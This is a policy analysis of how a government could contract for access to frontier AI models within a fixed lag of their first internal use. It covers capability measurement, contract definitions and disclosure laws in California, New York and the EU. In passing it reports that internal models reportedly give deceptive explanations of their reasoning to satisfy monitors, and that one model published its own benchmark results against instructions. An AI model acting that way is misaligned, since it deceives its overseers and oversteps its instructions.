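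Changes in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the comparison, because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a model's −log p values for a text add up to 900. If the tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If a newer tokenizer cuts it into 900 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the log-perplexity is 1.00, although the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the flat stretch between those models may be an artefact. The comparison of GPT-6.2 with its unreleased successor is safer if both use the same tokenizer.

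Loss figures are even harder to compare across developers. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, far below OpenAI's best figure in 2026, but nobody thinks Claude 1 was the better model. Each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, according to a reply from Kaplan reported in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A shared test would help. HeadTopics reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a recipient cannot run that test on a model it does not have.

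### Reactions, and Anthropic's own chart

Early reactions were mostly positive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track". Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

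Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI, and its disclosure is more useful to a recipient. The chart includes three unreleased models, which 机器之心 dates to August, September and November 2026. Their losses were 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, against 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. They scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan's caption confirms that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest in internal deployment. Anthropic thus revealed that a hidden model existed, roughly how good it was and that staff were using it, which developers rarely do.

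These figures allow a rough check of the inequality R(t) ≥ F(t − L). On 4 December a customer had access to Fable 5.2, which had a capability score of 179.4. The September model had already passed that score, so the customer was at least 65 days behind, counting from the last day of September. The August model had scored lower, so if no other internal model was stronger in August, the customer was at most 125 days behind. By this measure, Fable 5.2 would therefore have met a 180-day guarantee.

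The check depends entirely on Anthropic, which chose the models, ran the tests and supplied the dates. It tested Claude models with its best internal settings, which a recipient may not be able to reproduce. If Anthropic left a stronger August model off the chart, the real lag could exceed 125 days. The index averages many benchmarks, so a state that wants help defending its networks might be much further behind in that skill. Even so, a dated series of scores for internal models is close to what a recipient would want from a developer every month, and Anthropic's chart shows that a company can produce one.

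Anthropic's lead in November seems to have been larger than OpenAI's. Its newest internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, or about six months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. But Anthropic has been improving faster than that, gaining 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2, which Tech Trenches says was released on 9 November (机器之心 says September, probably by mistake). At Anthropic's rate, the lead is between three and four months.

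Kaplan's main objection to perplexity was that it would be a poor basis for limits on AI development, and his reasons apply equally to a recipient that relies on it. A developer can easily make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how it winds down the last stage of pretraining. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose models by their loss. Making a capability score look worse would require weakening the product or lying about it. A recipient should therefore treat voluntarily reported loss figures as fairly accurate while nothing depends on them, and trust them less once a contract does.

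### Trends and ceilings

A recipient without a chart of internal models can try to extrapolate from released ones. It plots their scores against time and extends the trend by the length of time the developer holds models before release. At 14 points a year, a two-month hold is worth about 2.3 points on Epoch AI's index. That is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3, for example, is 3.2 points wide (145.3 to 148.5). Even a perfect trend could not show whether a developer had held a model for two months or released it at once.

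The trend itself also changes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. In February, when Anthropic was holding Mythos back, a recipient extrapolating from the released Claude models would have greatly underestimated the company's internal frontier.

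Extrapolation also needs tests that strong models have not mastered, and these are running out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. A much stronger successor could gain at most two points on the first test and none on the second. If an evaluator reported that both models had near-perfect scores, the recipient might conclude that the developer had made no progress.

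METR's limit of 16 hours has the same effect. Suppose a released model has a true time horizon of 16 hours and an internal model has one of 64 hours. METR could reliably report only "at least 16 hours" for each. If the horizon doubles every four months, the internal model would be eight months ahead, which is longer than the 180 days in the running example. METR could raise the limit by writing longer tasks, but skilled people would need time to write each task and then complete it for comparison, and new models would soon reach the new limit.

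Public evaluations can also stop. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #172*, published in June, that the US government had told CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing evaluations. A recipient that relied on them would have lost a source of evidence on the orders of the government most likely to guarantee its access.

### Research done by AI, and computing capacity

Some developers publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Tech Trenches reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. The increase could mean that staff have a much stronger model than customers do, but it could also come from the strong models Anthropic released in the same months, or from staff learning to use the available models better. A recipient with its own AI researchers could try the released model on similar work. If it did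 far worse than the developer's figure suggested, the recipient would have a reason to ask which model the developer was using, though differences in staff and tools could also explain the gap.

The figures are more useful for judging how far behind a fixed lag will leave the recipient. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company's capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If time horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, the same 180-day lag would make the developer's time horizon almost eight times as long as the recipient's, rather than 2.8 times.

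Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version contains perplexity scores for Anthropic's models, though he says he has no private information.

Estimates of computing capacity start from things that are hard to hide, such as data centres and their power supply. An analyst estimates how many chips a site holds and how much useful computation they do per second, then works out how long a training run of a given size would take. At 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, for example, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days, and one of 10^25 about three days. The developer could therefore have trained a dozen models of the larger size there in a year, but the analyst cannot tell from this estimate how many it did train, or whether the chips were serving customers instead.

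Capacity is a limited guide because strong models do not always need enormous training runs, and a new site's opening date gives an earliest day only for models that need that site. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If he is right, capacity may still constrain a developer's very biggest models. A recipient can infer very little about the other models from the absence of a new data centre.

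### What silence is worth

Usually a recipient will see no sign of a hidden model, and it needs to know how far this should reassure it. Suppose it starts by thinking there is a 60% chance that the developer has a stronger model in-house. If such a model exists, the chance that three months pass without a leak, an incident or a publicised result is 70%. If there is no such model, there is nothing to see, and the chance of silence is 100%. After three quiet months, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a hidden model exists:

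(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.42 / 0.82 ≈ 0.51

Silence has lowered the estimate by only nine points, because silence was likely either way. If each further quarter were an independent chance for something to get out, the estimate would fall to 0.42 after six months and 0.34 after nine. But the quarters are probably not independent. A developer that kept a model secret for three months has shown either that it is good at keeping secrets or that only a few staff use the model. If such a developer has a 95% chance of keeping the model secret for another quarter, a quiet quarter lowers the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.59.

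The numbers are hypothetical. For OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, the starting estimate should be close to 1, since both had just published figures for unreleased models. The calculation applies better to a developer that has disclosed nothing similar. Silence would be informative if a hidden model were less likely to stay hidden. If the developer had to report new internal models, and outside checks would miss a hidden one only 10% of the time, the same quarter of silence would lower the estimate from 0.60 to 0.13.

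## Choosing the model and the date from which the lag is counted

A recipient outside the developer will rarely learn the day staff began using a model, but it can settle in negotiations which day will count and who has to prove that date. The contract has to specify the clock event, which starts the lag, and the reference model, against which the parties measure the lag.

The lag could plausibly be counted from the end of pretraining, first internal deployment, the first test by an outside body, the announcement, or general release. The table applies a 180-day lag from each, for model K and for Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes that K's pretraining ended on 1 December and its general release was on 1 August.

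| Clock event | Model K | K due | Mythos Preview | Mythos due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1 December | 30 May | Unknown | Unknown |
| First internal deployment | 1 March | 28 August | 24 February 2026 | 23 August |
| First outside test | 10 April | 7 October | March, day unknown | 27 September at the latest |
| Announcement | 1 June | 28 November | 7 April | 4 October |
| General release | 1 August | 28 January | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 6 December |

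The February and April dates for Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, and the June date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Counting the lag from general release instead of first internal deployment would have delayed a recipient's access by 105 days.

### Who can see each event

The developer's engineers know when pretraining ends, and the cloud company whose chips they use may know too. A regulator may know that a run is under way. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 training operations or they expect it to. That notice concerns the amount of computation, so it does not establish when the run ends. A developer could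 delay the end by continuing to train at a low rate.

Counting the lag from pretraining would expose the recipient to little delay, but few developers would sign such a clause. A freshly pretrained model may need months of reinforcement learning before it is useful. In the example, the developer would have to provide access to K two days before it was ready to announce the model. It would also have to provide any later model built on the same pretraining almost as soon as that model existed, because the 180 days would already have run out.

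Staff can see when a model is first deployed internally, and the developer's access logs record it. Safety procedures now also help establish the date. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, mention a 24-hour window for stress tests before Anthropic deployed the model widely among its staff. A sign-off at the end of such a window leaves a dated record.

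Some outsiders could now see that record too. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Those tasks don't include dating a model's first use, though an embedded assessor could probably do it. The developer could still record a later date by calling early use a pilot, or by counting from the day all staff got the model instead of the day the first few did. The recipient would then wait longer than the agreed 180 days and would probably never find out.

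The developer and the tester both know when an outside test began, and the tester has less reason to misstate the date. But the developer decides whom to invite and when, and it may invite nobody. It could also dispute who counts as an outsider, since embedded assessors belong to other organisations but work inside the developer. K's recipient would wait 40 days longer under this rule, and more if the developer postponed the invitation.

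Everyone can see an announcement, but the developer picks the day, and the parties may disagree about what counts as an announcement. A recipient could say that OpenAI announced Astra on 1 August, when it credited mathematical results to an internal version, while OpenAI would probably say 3 September.

General release is the easiest event to confirm, because anyone can try to sign up, but it is also the easiest to postpone, because a developer can keep supplying only a few chosen customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in hacking, available to selected customers of one of its security programmes. OpenAI plans to extend it to every approved customer of that programme, which is still far from general release. A recipient whose lag is counted from general release could wait indefinitely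 for a model that companies elsewhere were already using.

### The argument for counting from public release

Counting the lag from public release has several advantages. Both sides can see when a model is released, so nobody has to inspect logs or argue about what staff were doing on a given date. The developer gives up no secrets, so it is more likely to sign. It also has a reason to release each model, because it earns nothing from customers while the model stays in-house.

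The recipient could allow for the hidden period by negotiating a shorter lag. If it expects a hold of 60 days, a lag of 120 days from the announcement should be worth the same as 180 days from internal use. K, which was held for 92 days, would then be delivered on 29 September, 212 days after staff first used it. For a model held as long as GPT-4, the wait could reach 345 days. A shorter lag corrects for the average hold, but the recipient still waits an extra day for every day the actual hold exceeds its estimate, and the developer decides how long the hold lasts.

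Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, give two reasons why a developer might wait a long time to release a model. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to the developer's own laboratory than to its customers. And in a market where the leader takes most of the profit, a public release lets competitors use the leader's best model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will never sell its earlier models. If that company promised access at a fixed lag after release, the promise would give nobody access to any model before the superintelligence was released.

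For now, commercial pressure still pushes developers to release their models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has decided to keep its whole next generation in-house, and that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the reports of staff concern. But a state that gives up frontier development does so for years, and the sources who spoke to Mills were already debating whether to keep models for internal use only.

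A better objection to counting from internal use is that it could oblige a developer to hand over a model it thinks too dangerous to release. The worry is reasonable because, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. But a developer whose own staff keep using such a model has already accepted much of the risk.

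Giving the recipient the model adds some risk, because each new group of users brings another chance of theft or misuse, and the recipient's officials will know the model less well than its makers. A reasonable compromise would let the developer withhold a model on safety grounds only while it also withholds the model from its own staff. The recipient's first users could work on the developer's servers, under the same monitoring as employees.

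### Two definitions of internal deployment

If the lag runs from first internal deployment, the parties need to agree on what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words and adds that the system must be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development.

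Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusivity test. They count a model as internally deployed when the developer uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that only the developer can use.

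Mythos Preview shows how the two tests differ. Anthropic's staff used it widely during the later stages of its development, and Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity. From 7 April about 50 outside organisations could use it too, so it no longer met the exclusivity test. It still met the privileged-task test, and staff were presumably doing the same work with it as before.

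The exclusivity test has a worse flaw for a lag guarantee. If a developer gave one friendly outsider an account on the day its staff got the model, the model would never have been exclusive to the developer, so on a literal reading the 180 days would never begin. GPT-4 comes close to this case. Stix and colleagues cite it as a model that OpenAI had in-house for six months, but outside experts were testing it from the month its training ended.

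The privileged-task test misses other models. Stix and colleagues describe TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only internally, to write code for Instagram and Facebook. Work on a social media product probably falls outside the list of privileged tasks, as does mathematics. If OpenAI's staff had used the model behind the 722 manuscripts only to prove theorems, it would have passed the exclusivity test but failed the privileged-task test. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers are very likely to use any exclusive model for privileged tasks as well. That is probably true of general-purpose models, but the recipient would have to prove both when staff got the model and what they did with it.

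A lag guarantee needs a wider definition than either, because the recipient cares about any advantage the model gives. Any use for real work should count, regardless of who else has access. Real work is hard to separate from testing, however. Kwon and Casper note that a model can move gradually from experiment to everyday reliance, with no single moment of deployment. Two US state laws use the term "extensive" internal use without specifying how much use that is, and a contract that copied the term would be just as unclear.

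A more precise test is what the developer does with the model's outputs. Staff who ask K to fix a bug are testing it if they delete the answer, and using it if they merge the fix into the company's code. By this test, a model is in use by the day the developer publishes its proofs, even if every mathematician involved calls the work an experiment.

### Combining events, and what each rule rewards

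Let u be the day the developer first uses a model internally, c the day of the event that starts the lag, and L the lag in days. The developer's lead over the recipient on that model is then L + (c − u) days. Each rule can be judged by what the developer gains from moving u or c.

If the clock starts at internal use, c equals u and the lead is always L. If the developer postpones internal use of K by ten days, delivery also moves back ten days, so the lead is unchanged and the developer loses ten days of K's help while its competitors keep working. Under this rule, the developer has no reason to postpone internal use, but it does have a reason to misreport the date.

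If the clock starts at the first outside test, each day's delay in testing adds a day to the lead. This would discourage the tests that provide the recipient's best independent evidence, so the rule would be bad even for a recipient that cared only about punctual delivery. Counting from the announcement or from general release also rewards delay. Counting from pretraining would instead give the developer a reason to rush, because K's lead would be only 90 days and each extra day of safety checks before staff could use K would shorten it.

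A common proposal is to start the clock at the earliest of several events, such as internal use, outside testing and announcement. For K, the earliest is internal use on 1 March, so K is due on 28 August. If the developer hides its internal use, the recipient can still prove the outside test and claim K by 7 October. If the test is secret too, the recipient can use the announcement to claim K by 28 November. Each extra event limits what the developer can gain by concealing the others.

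The earliest-of rule works badly when outside testing comes before staff use, because it gives the developer a reason to keep evaluators out until its staff have started. An outside evaluator might well start while OpenAI is still running the alignment tests that precede staff use. If an evaluator began testing K on 10 February and staff began using it on 1 March, K would be due on 9 August, and the developer would lose 19 days of its lead for having allowed the early test.

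The contract can avoid this by treating outside tests and announcements as evidence of internal use. The developer would have to accept that staff were using K by 10 April unless its dated records proved that they started later. An honest developer would then lose nothing by inviting evaluators early, but one that wanted to hide its internal use would still have a reason to avoid them, because a test limits how late a start date it can claim.

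A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how a trigger that one side controls may need to be revised. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed test. The software developer Simon Willison, who has traced the provision's history, notes that documents once tied it to profits of about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, "whichever is first", according to OpenAI. The panel reduced OpenAI's control over the trigger, and the 2030 limit ensured that the research rights would end even if nobody declared AGI. A lag guarantee could also use a calendar date, which helps with the first of the difficult cases below.

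### Cases that fit the definitions badly

Some models never reach a finished version. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer has little need for stable versions of a model that no customer depends on. Staff can keep fine-tuning it (training it further on particular data) and split it into variants that develop separately. The developer could deliver the March version of K on 28 August, claim to have delivered K, and never update it. EU guidance would lend the claim some support, because it treats everything the original provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

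The parties can solve this by freezing a copy of the model on the first day of each month and treating each copy as a separate model. An improvement made just after one copy is frozen would not be included until the next, almost a month later, so the contract should count each copy's lag from a month before it was frozen. The lag for the copy frozen on 1 April would start on 1 March, and access would fall due on 28 August. By then, staff would have had the improvements made since the previous copy for 149 to 179 days. Charnock and colleagues also find no natural moment for reporting on internal models, and propose a report after each significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Ninety days is too long an interval for a lag guarantee, because it is half the promised lag.

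A fine-tuned variant should count as a separate model if it beats the recipient's best model on any agreed test. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. But computation is a poor guide to what a variant can do. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. A state that had GPT-6 Astra but not the cyber variant might be well behind in the skill it needed most, even if the variant took little extra training.

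The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can also produce much better results with more computation. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and someone can check which answers are right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten attempts and more than 99% for fifty. Charnock and colleagues warn that computation spent on running a model can raise its effective capability far beyond what its training would suggest. A recipient limited to one attempt would have K but not the capability that the developer gets from it with many attempts. The contract should treat a configuration that uses more computation as a new version once staff use it for work, and should let the recipient run the same configuration, at its own expense if necessary.

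Developers also keep versions that comply with any request, known as helpful-only models, because safeguards get in the way of some research. The recipient has no strong claim to these, and asking for them would probably end the negotiation, but its cyber defenders have a claim to the same access as the developer's most trusted customers. Axios reported that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it worked with the US government to lift some safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The parties could agree to count the lag from the date staff start using a helpful-only version, and to give the recipient's defenders, when the lag ends, the version with the lightest safeguards available to any private customer.

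A model built for one government falls outside both published definitions of internal deployment, because the developer's staff may never use it for work and it is not exclusive to the developer. That government is likely to be the guarantor, which will want a national security exemption. A narrow exemption could cover only versions trained on classified data. The lag for the general model underlying them would still be counted from the day anyone first used it, inside or outside the developer. The recipient would find this very hard to check and should treat it as one of the weakest parts of the agreement.

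The last case is the research model that a developer never means to sell. Developers may resist including such models, but a contract can name them, as Microsoft's did when it defined research property to include "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The unreleased "research" version of Claude shows why they matter. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used it for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that two groups that maintain proof-checking software and its library said they had verified the result. A model's abilities don't depend on whether its developer plans to sell it. Counting every research model would be impractical, because developers train many that are worse than their products, so the contract should cover only those that beat the recipient's best model on an agreed test.

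### A model clause

The following wording puts these choices together. The bracketed figure is open to negotiation.

1. The Developer shall give the Recipient access to each Reference Model, or to an Equal Model, within [180] days of its Start Date.
2. A Reference Model is any model, version or configuration that beats everything available to the Recipient by more than the Margin on at least one Agreed Test, whatever its purpose and whether or not the Developer releases it.
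3. The Start Date is the first day on which anyone, inside or outside the Developer, or any automated system, used the Reference Model for anything but testing.
4. Testing means use whose outputs enter no model, product, code base or publication, apart from reports on the test itself.
5. Unless the Developer's dated records prove a later day, the Start Date is no later than the day an outside body first tested the Reference Model or the day the Developer announced it, whichever came first.
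6. If the Developer changes a Reference Model after its Start Date, the version in use on the first day of each later month is a new Reference Model, with a Start Date one month earlier.
7. An Equal Model scores no more than the Margin below the Reference Model on every Agreed Test, with the same computation for each task.
8. The Developer may withhold a Reference Model on safety grounds only while it also withholds the model from its own staff.

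"Equal Model" lets the developer keep a particular model private as long as it supplies one that is as good. The term needs a numerical threshold because marketing claims are loose. OpenAI, for example, advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. Without one, a developer could supply a model like Sol in place of one like Astra and claim to have kept its promise. Requiring the same computation for each task also stops the developer from matching scores by giving the substitute much more computation in the test than the recipient could afford in practice.

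The Margin allows for noise in the tests, but a wider margin can leave the recipient further behind. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, one point on its index represents about 26 days of progress. A margin of three points, roughly the width of the confidence interval for o3, would therefore let a developer supply a model 78 days further behind and still comply. The parties should repeat the tests until they can justify a margin of about one point, and should set the margin separately for each field. The words "Every Agreed Test" also matter, since an average could hide a large gap in cyber security behind good scores in mathematics. The parties will need to replace the tests regularly, because models keep reaching the top of the old ones.

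"Anyone, inside or outside the Developer" removes the exclusivity problem and covers customers, contractors and the guarantor's own agencies. "Any automated system" is included because developers increasingly let one AI model use another. K might write code for an older model for weeks before any employee used K. "Configuration" covers the same weights run with more computation.

Paragraph 4 lets the developer test for as long as it likes. A time limit would be simpler to enforce, but it would penalise a developer that spent three months checking a dangerous model before letting staff rely on it. Without a limit, staff may learn useful things from a model under test, and ideas in their heads never appear in a code base, so the recipient has to accept some loss.

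The phrase "dated records" in paragraph 5 puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence. Logs and safety sign-offs would normally be enough, but a developer could forge them, so the paragraph works best when someone outside the company has seen the originals. Paragraph 8 will probably be the hardest to negotiate. A developer may argue that a few of its specialists need to keep studying a dangerous model to fix it, and paragraph 4 permits that as long as the study stays within testing. The clause leaves out penalties for late delivery, which belong with the procedure for a suspected breach.

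Under the clause, the recipient gets K on 28 August if the developer reports its first use honestly. If the developer instead conceals the use in March and claims that staff began using K on 10 April, the day of the outside test, K would arrive on 7 October. That is 40 days late, but the recipient would have no reason to complain. The developer would have to produce false records to claim that use began any later than 10 April.

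## What existing law makes developers disclose about internal models

The model clause works best when someone outside the developer holds a dated record of a model's first use. Several laws already make developers report on internal models to a regulator, but none of the rules in force in December 2026 requires a developer to report the day its staff began using a model. Neither does the New York law that takes effect in January. The rules differ in what developers must disclose, how soon, and to whom.

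### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates frontier AI. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving an outsider access mainly for evaluation does not count. On deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. For model K, neither the staff's use from 1 March nor the outside test from 10 April would require a report. The developer would have to publish one only when customers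 got K, and it would not have to mention the earlier dates.

Every three months, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of how it has assessed the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading control. Developers submit the summaries through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

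If K's developer sent a summary on 28 February, the day before staff began using K, the next would be due on 28 May. The office would then hear about K 88 days after staff began using it and four days before the announcement. It might hear even later, because the developer can choose any other "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at least 33 days after its staff began using it, and a 33-day hold could easily begin and end between quarterly summaries.

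The summary might not mention K, because it has to cover only "any assessment" the developer has made. SB 53 does not require the developer to name the models it assessed, give their test scores or say when staff started using them. Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess the risks of internal use and how they review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively".

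A recipient also could not easily get the internal-use summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public-records law. Under the rules reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, the office or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The provision does not mention the summaries, so it is doubtful whether the office may share them even with the federal government. It does not list foreign governments as permitted recipients of either kind of document.

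Incident reports could reveal more about when a developer began using a model internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must state the date of the incident and whether it was associated with internal use. If it was, internal use had begun by that date. However, an incident counts only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

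It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report to California that its long-horizon model had posted its own benchmark results on GitHub against instructions. The incident happened by about 11 May, and nobody was hurt. If it counted as deception serious enough to require a report, and OpenAI noticed it at once, the report was due by about 26 May, almost eight weeks before the company told the public. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

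The computing threshold leaves an even larger gap. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's computing total. If McCandlish's figures also include them, those models are not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic has no duty to cover them in its summaries. A developer could therefore have a model that outperforms every model the recipient can use and have no duty to tell the state anything about it.

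SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. A false start date for K would probably not break this rule, because the date is not a statement about risk.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

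The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds and definition of deployment as SB 53. Large developers must send summaries of internal-use risk to a new office within the Department of Financial Services every three months. They can ask for a different schedule, but the office must approve it, whereas developers in California only have to give notice. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

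The two laws differ more on who may see the documents. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", a phrase the act does not define or limit to American bodies. A foreign ministry could therefore argue that it qualifies. The argument is weak, because the only body the act names is the state's attorney general, and the office may weigh trade secrets and national security before it sends anything. Still, this provision is the closest either state's law comes to letting a recipient of guaranteed access see a regulator's file on internal models.

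A recipient could not use New York's freedom of information law instead, because the act exempts incident reports and reports on internal use from it. The exemption for internal use refers to section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422, so a lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries. Even if that argument succeeded, the recipient would get only a summary.

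From January, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement includes the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to list its models. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, from which a recipient can learn only who is subject to the law.

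The penalties are small. A developer that fails to send a required document faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the law covers, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most about 0.2% of that revenue. A company that files no disclosure statement, or a false one, owes $1,000 a day. Only the state can bring a case, so a recipient could not sue over a misleading summary.

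The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer kept K in its Californian offices and data centres until release, it would not owe New York a summary covering K's use in March.

New York's power to make new rules could matter more than the duties it currently imposes. The office may consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A rule that made developers list their internal models, with the first day of use for each, seems to fit that description, since the office cannot judge the risks of models it doesn't know exist. Developers would object that a leaked list would help competitors or spies. A recipient could comment if the office consulted on such a rule. It could also ask the developer for a copy of whatever the developer files, because neither state's law stops a developer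 from sharing its own report.

### The European Union

The EU applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which usually means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so the EU rules would cover many models that SB 53 does not. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and the notice must include the estimated computation and how they estimated it, according to PPC Land.

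Suppose K's training passed 10^25 operations on 15 November, about two weeks before pretraining ended. The notice would be due by 29 November at the latest, three months before staff used K. The Commission would learn of K's existence far earlier than California's emergency office would. It would also learn how much computation had gone into K, but not what K could do or when staff began to use it.

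The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer has not yet released. The act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. For AI systems, meaning products or tools built around a model, it also covers "putting into service", which includes supply for the developer's own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that an unreleased model falls outside the act unless the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

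This exception could be large. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles, a model that its provider builds into such a system counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in operational use would qualify, because developers usually connect them to tools and company infrastructure. Developers would cite another part of the recital, which excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be absurd, because the act would then regulate weaker models inside internal systems and ignore the stronger ones.

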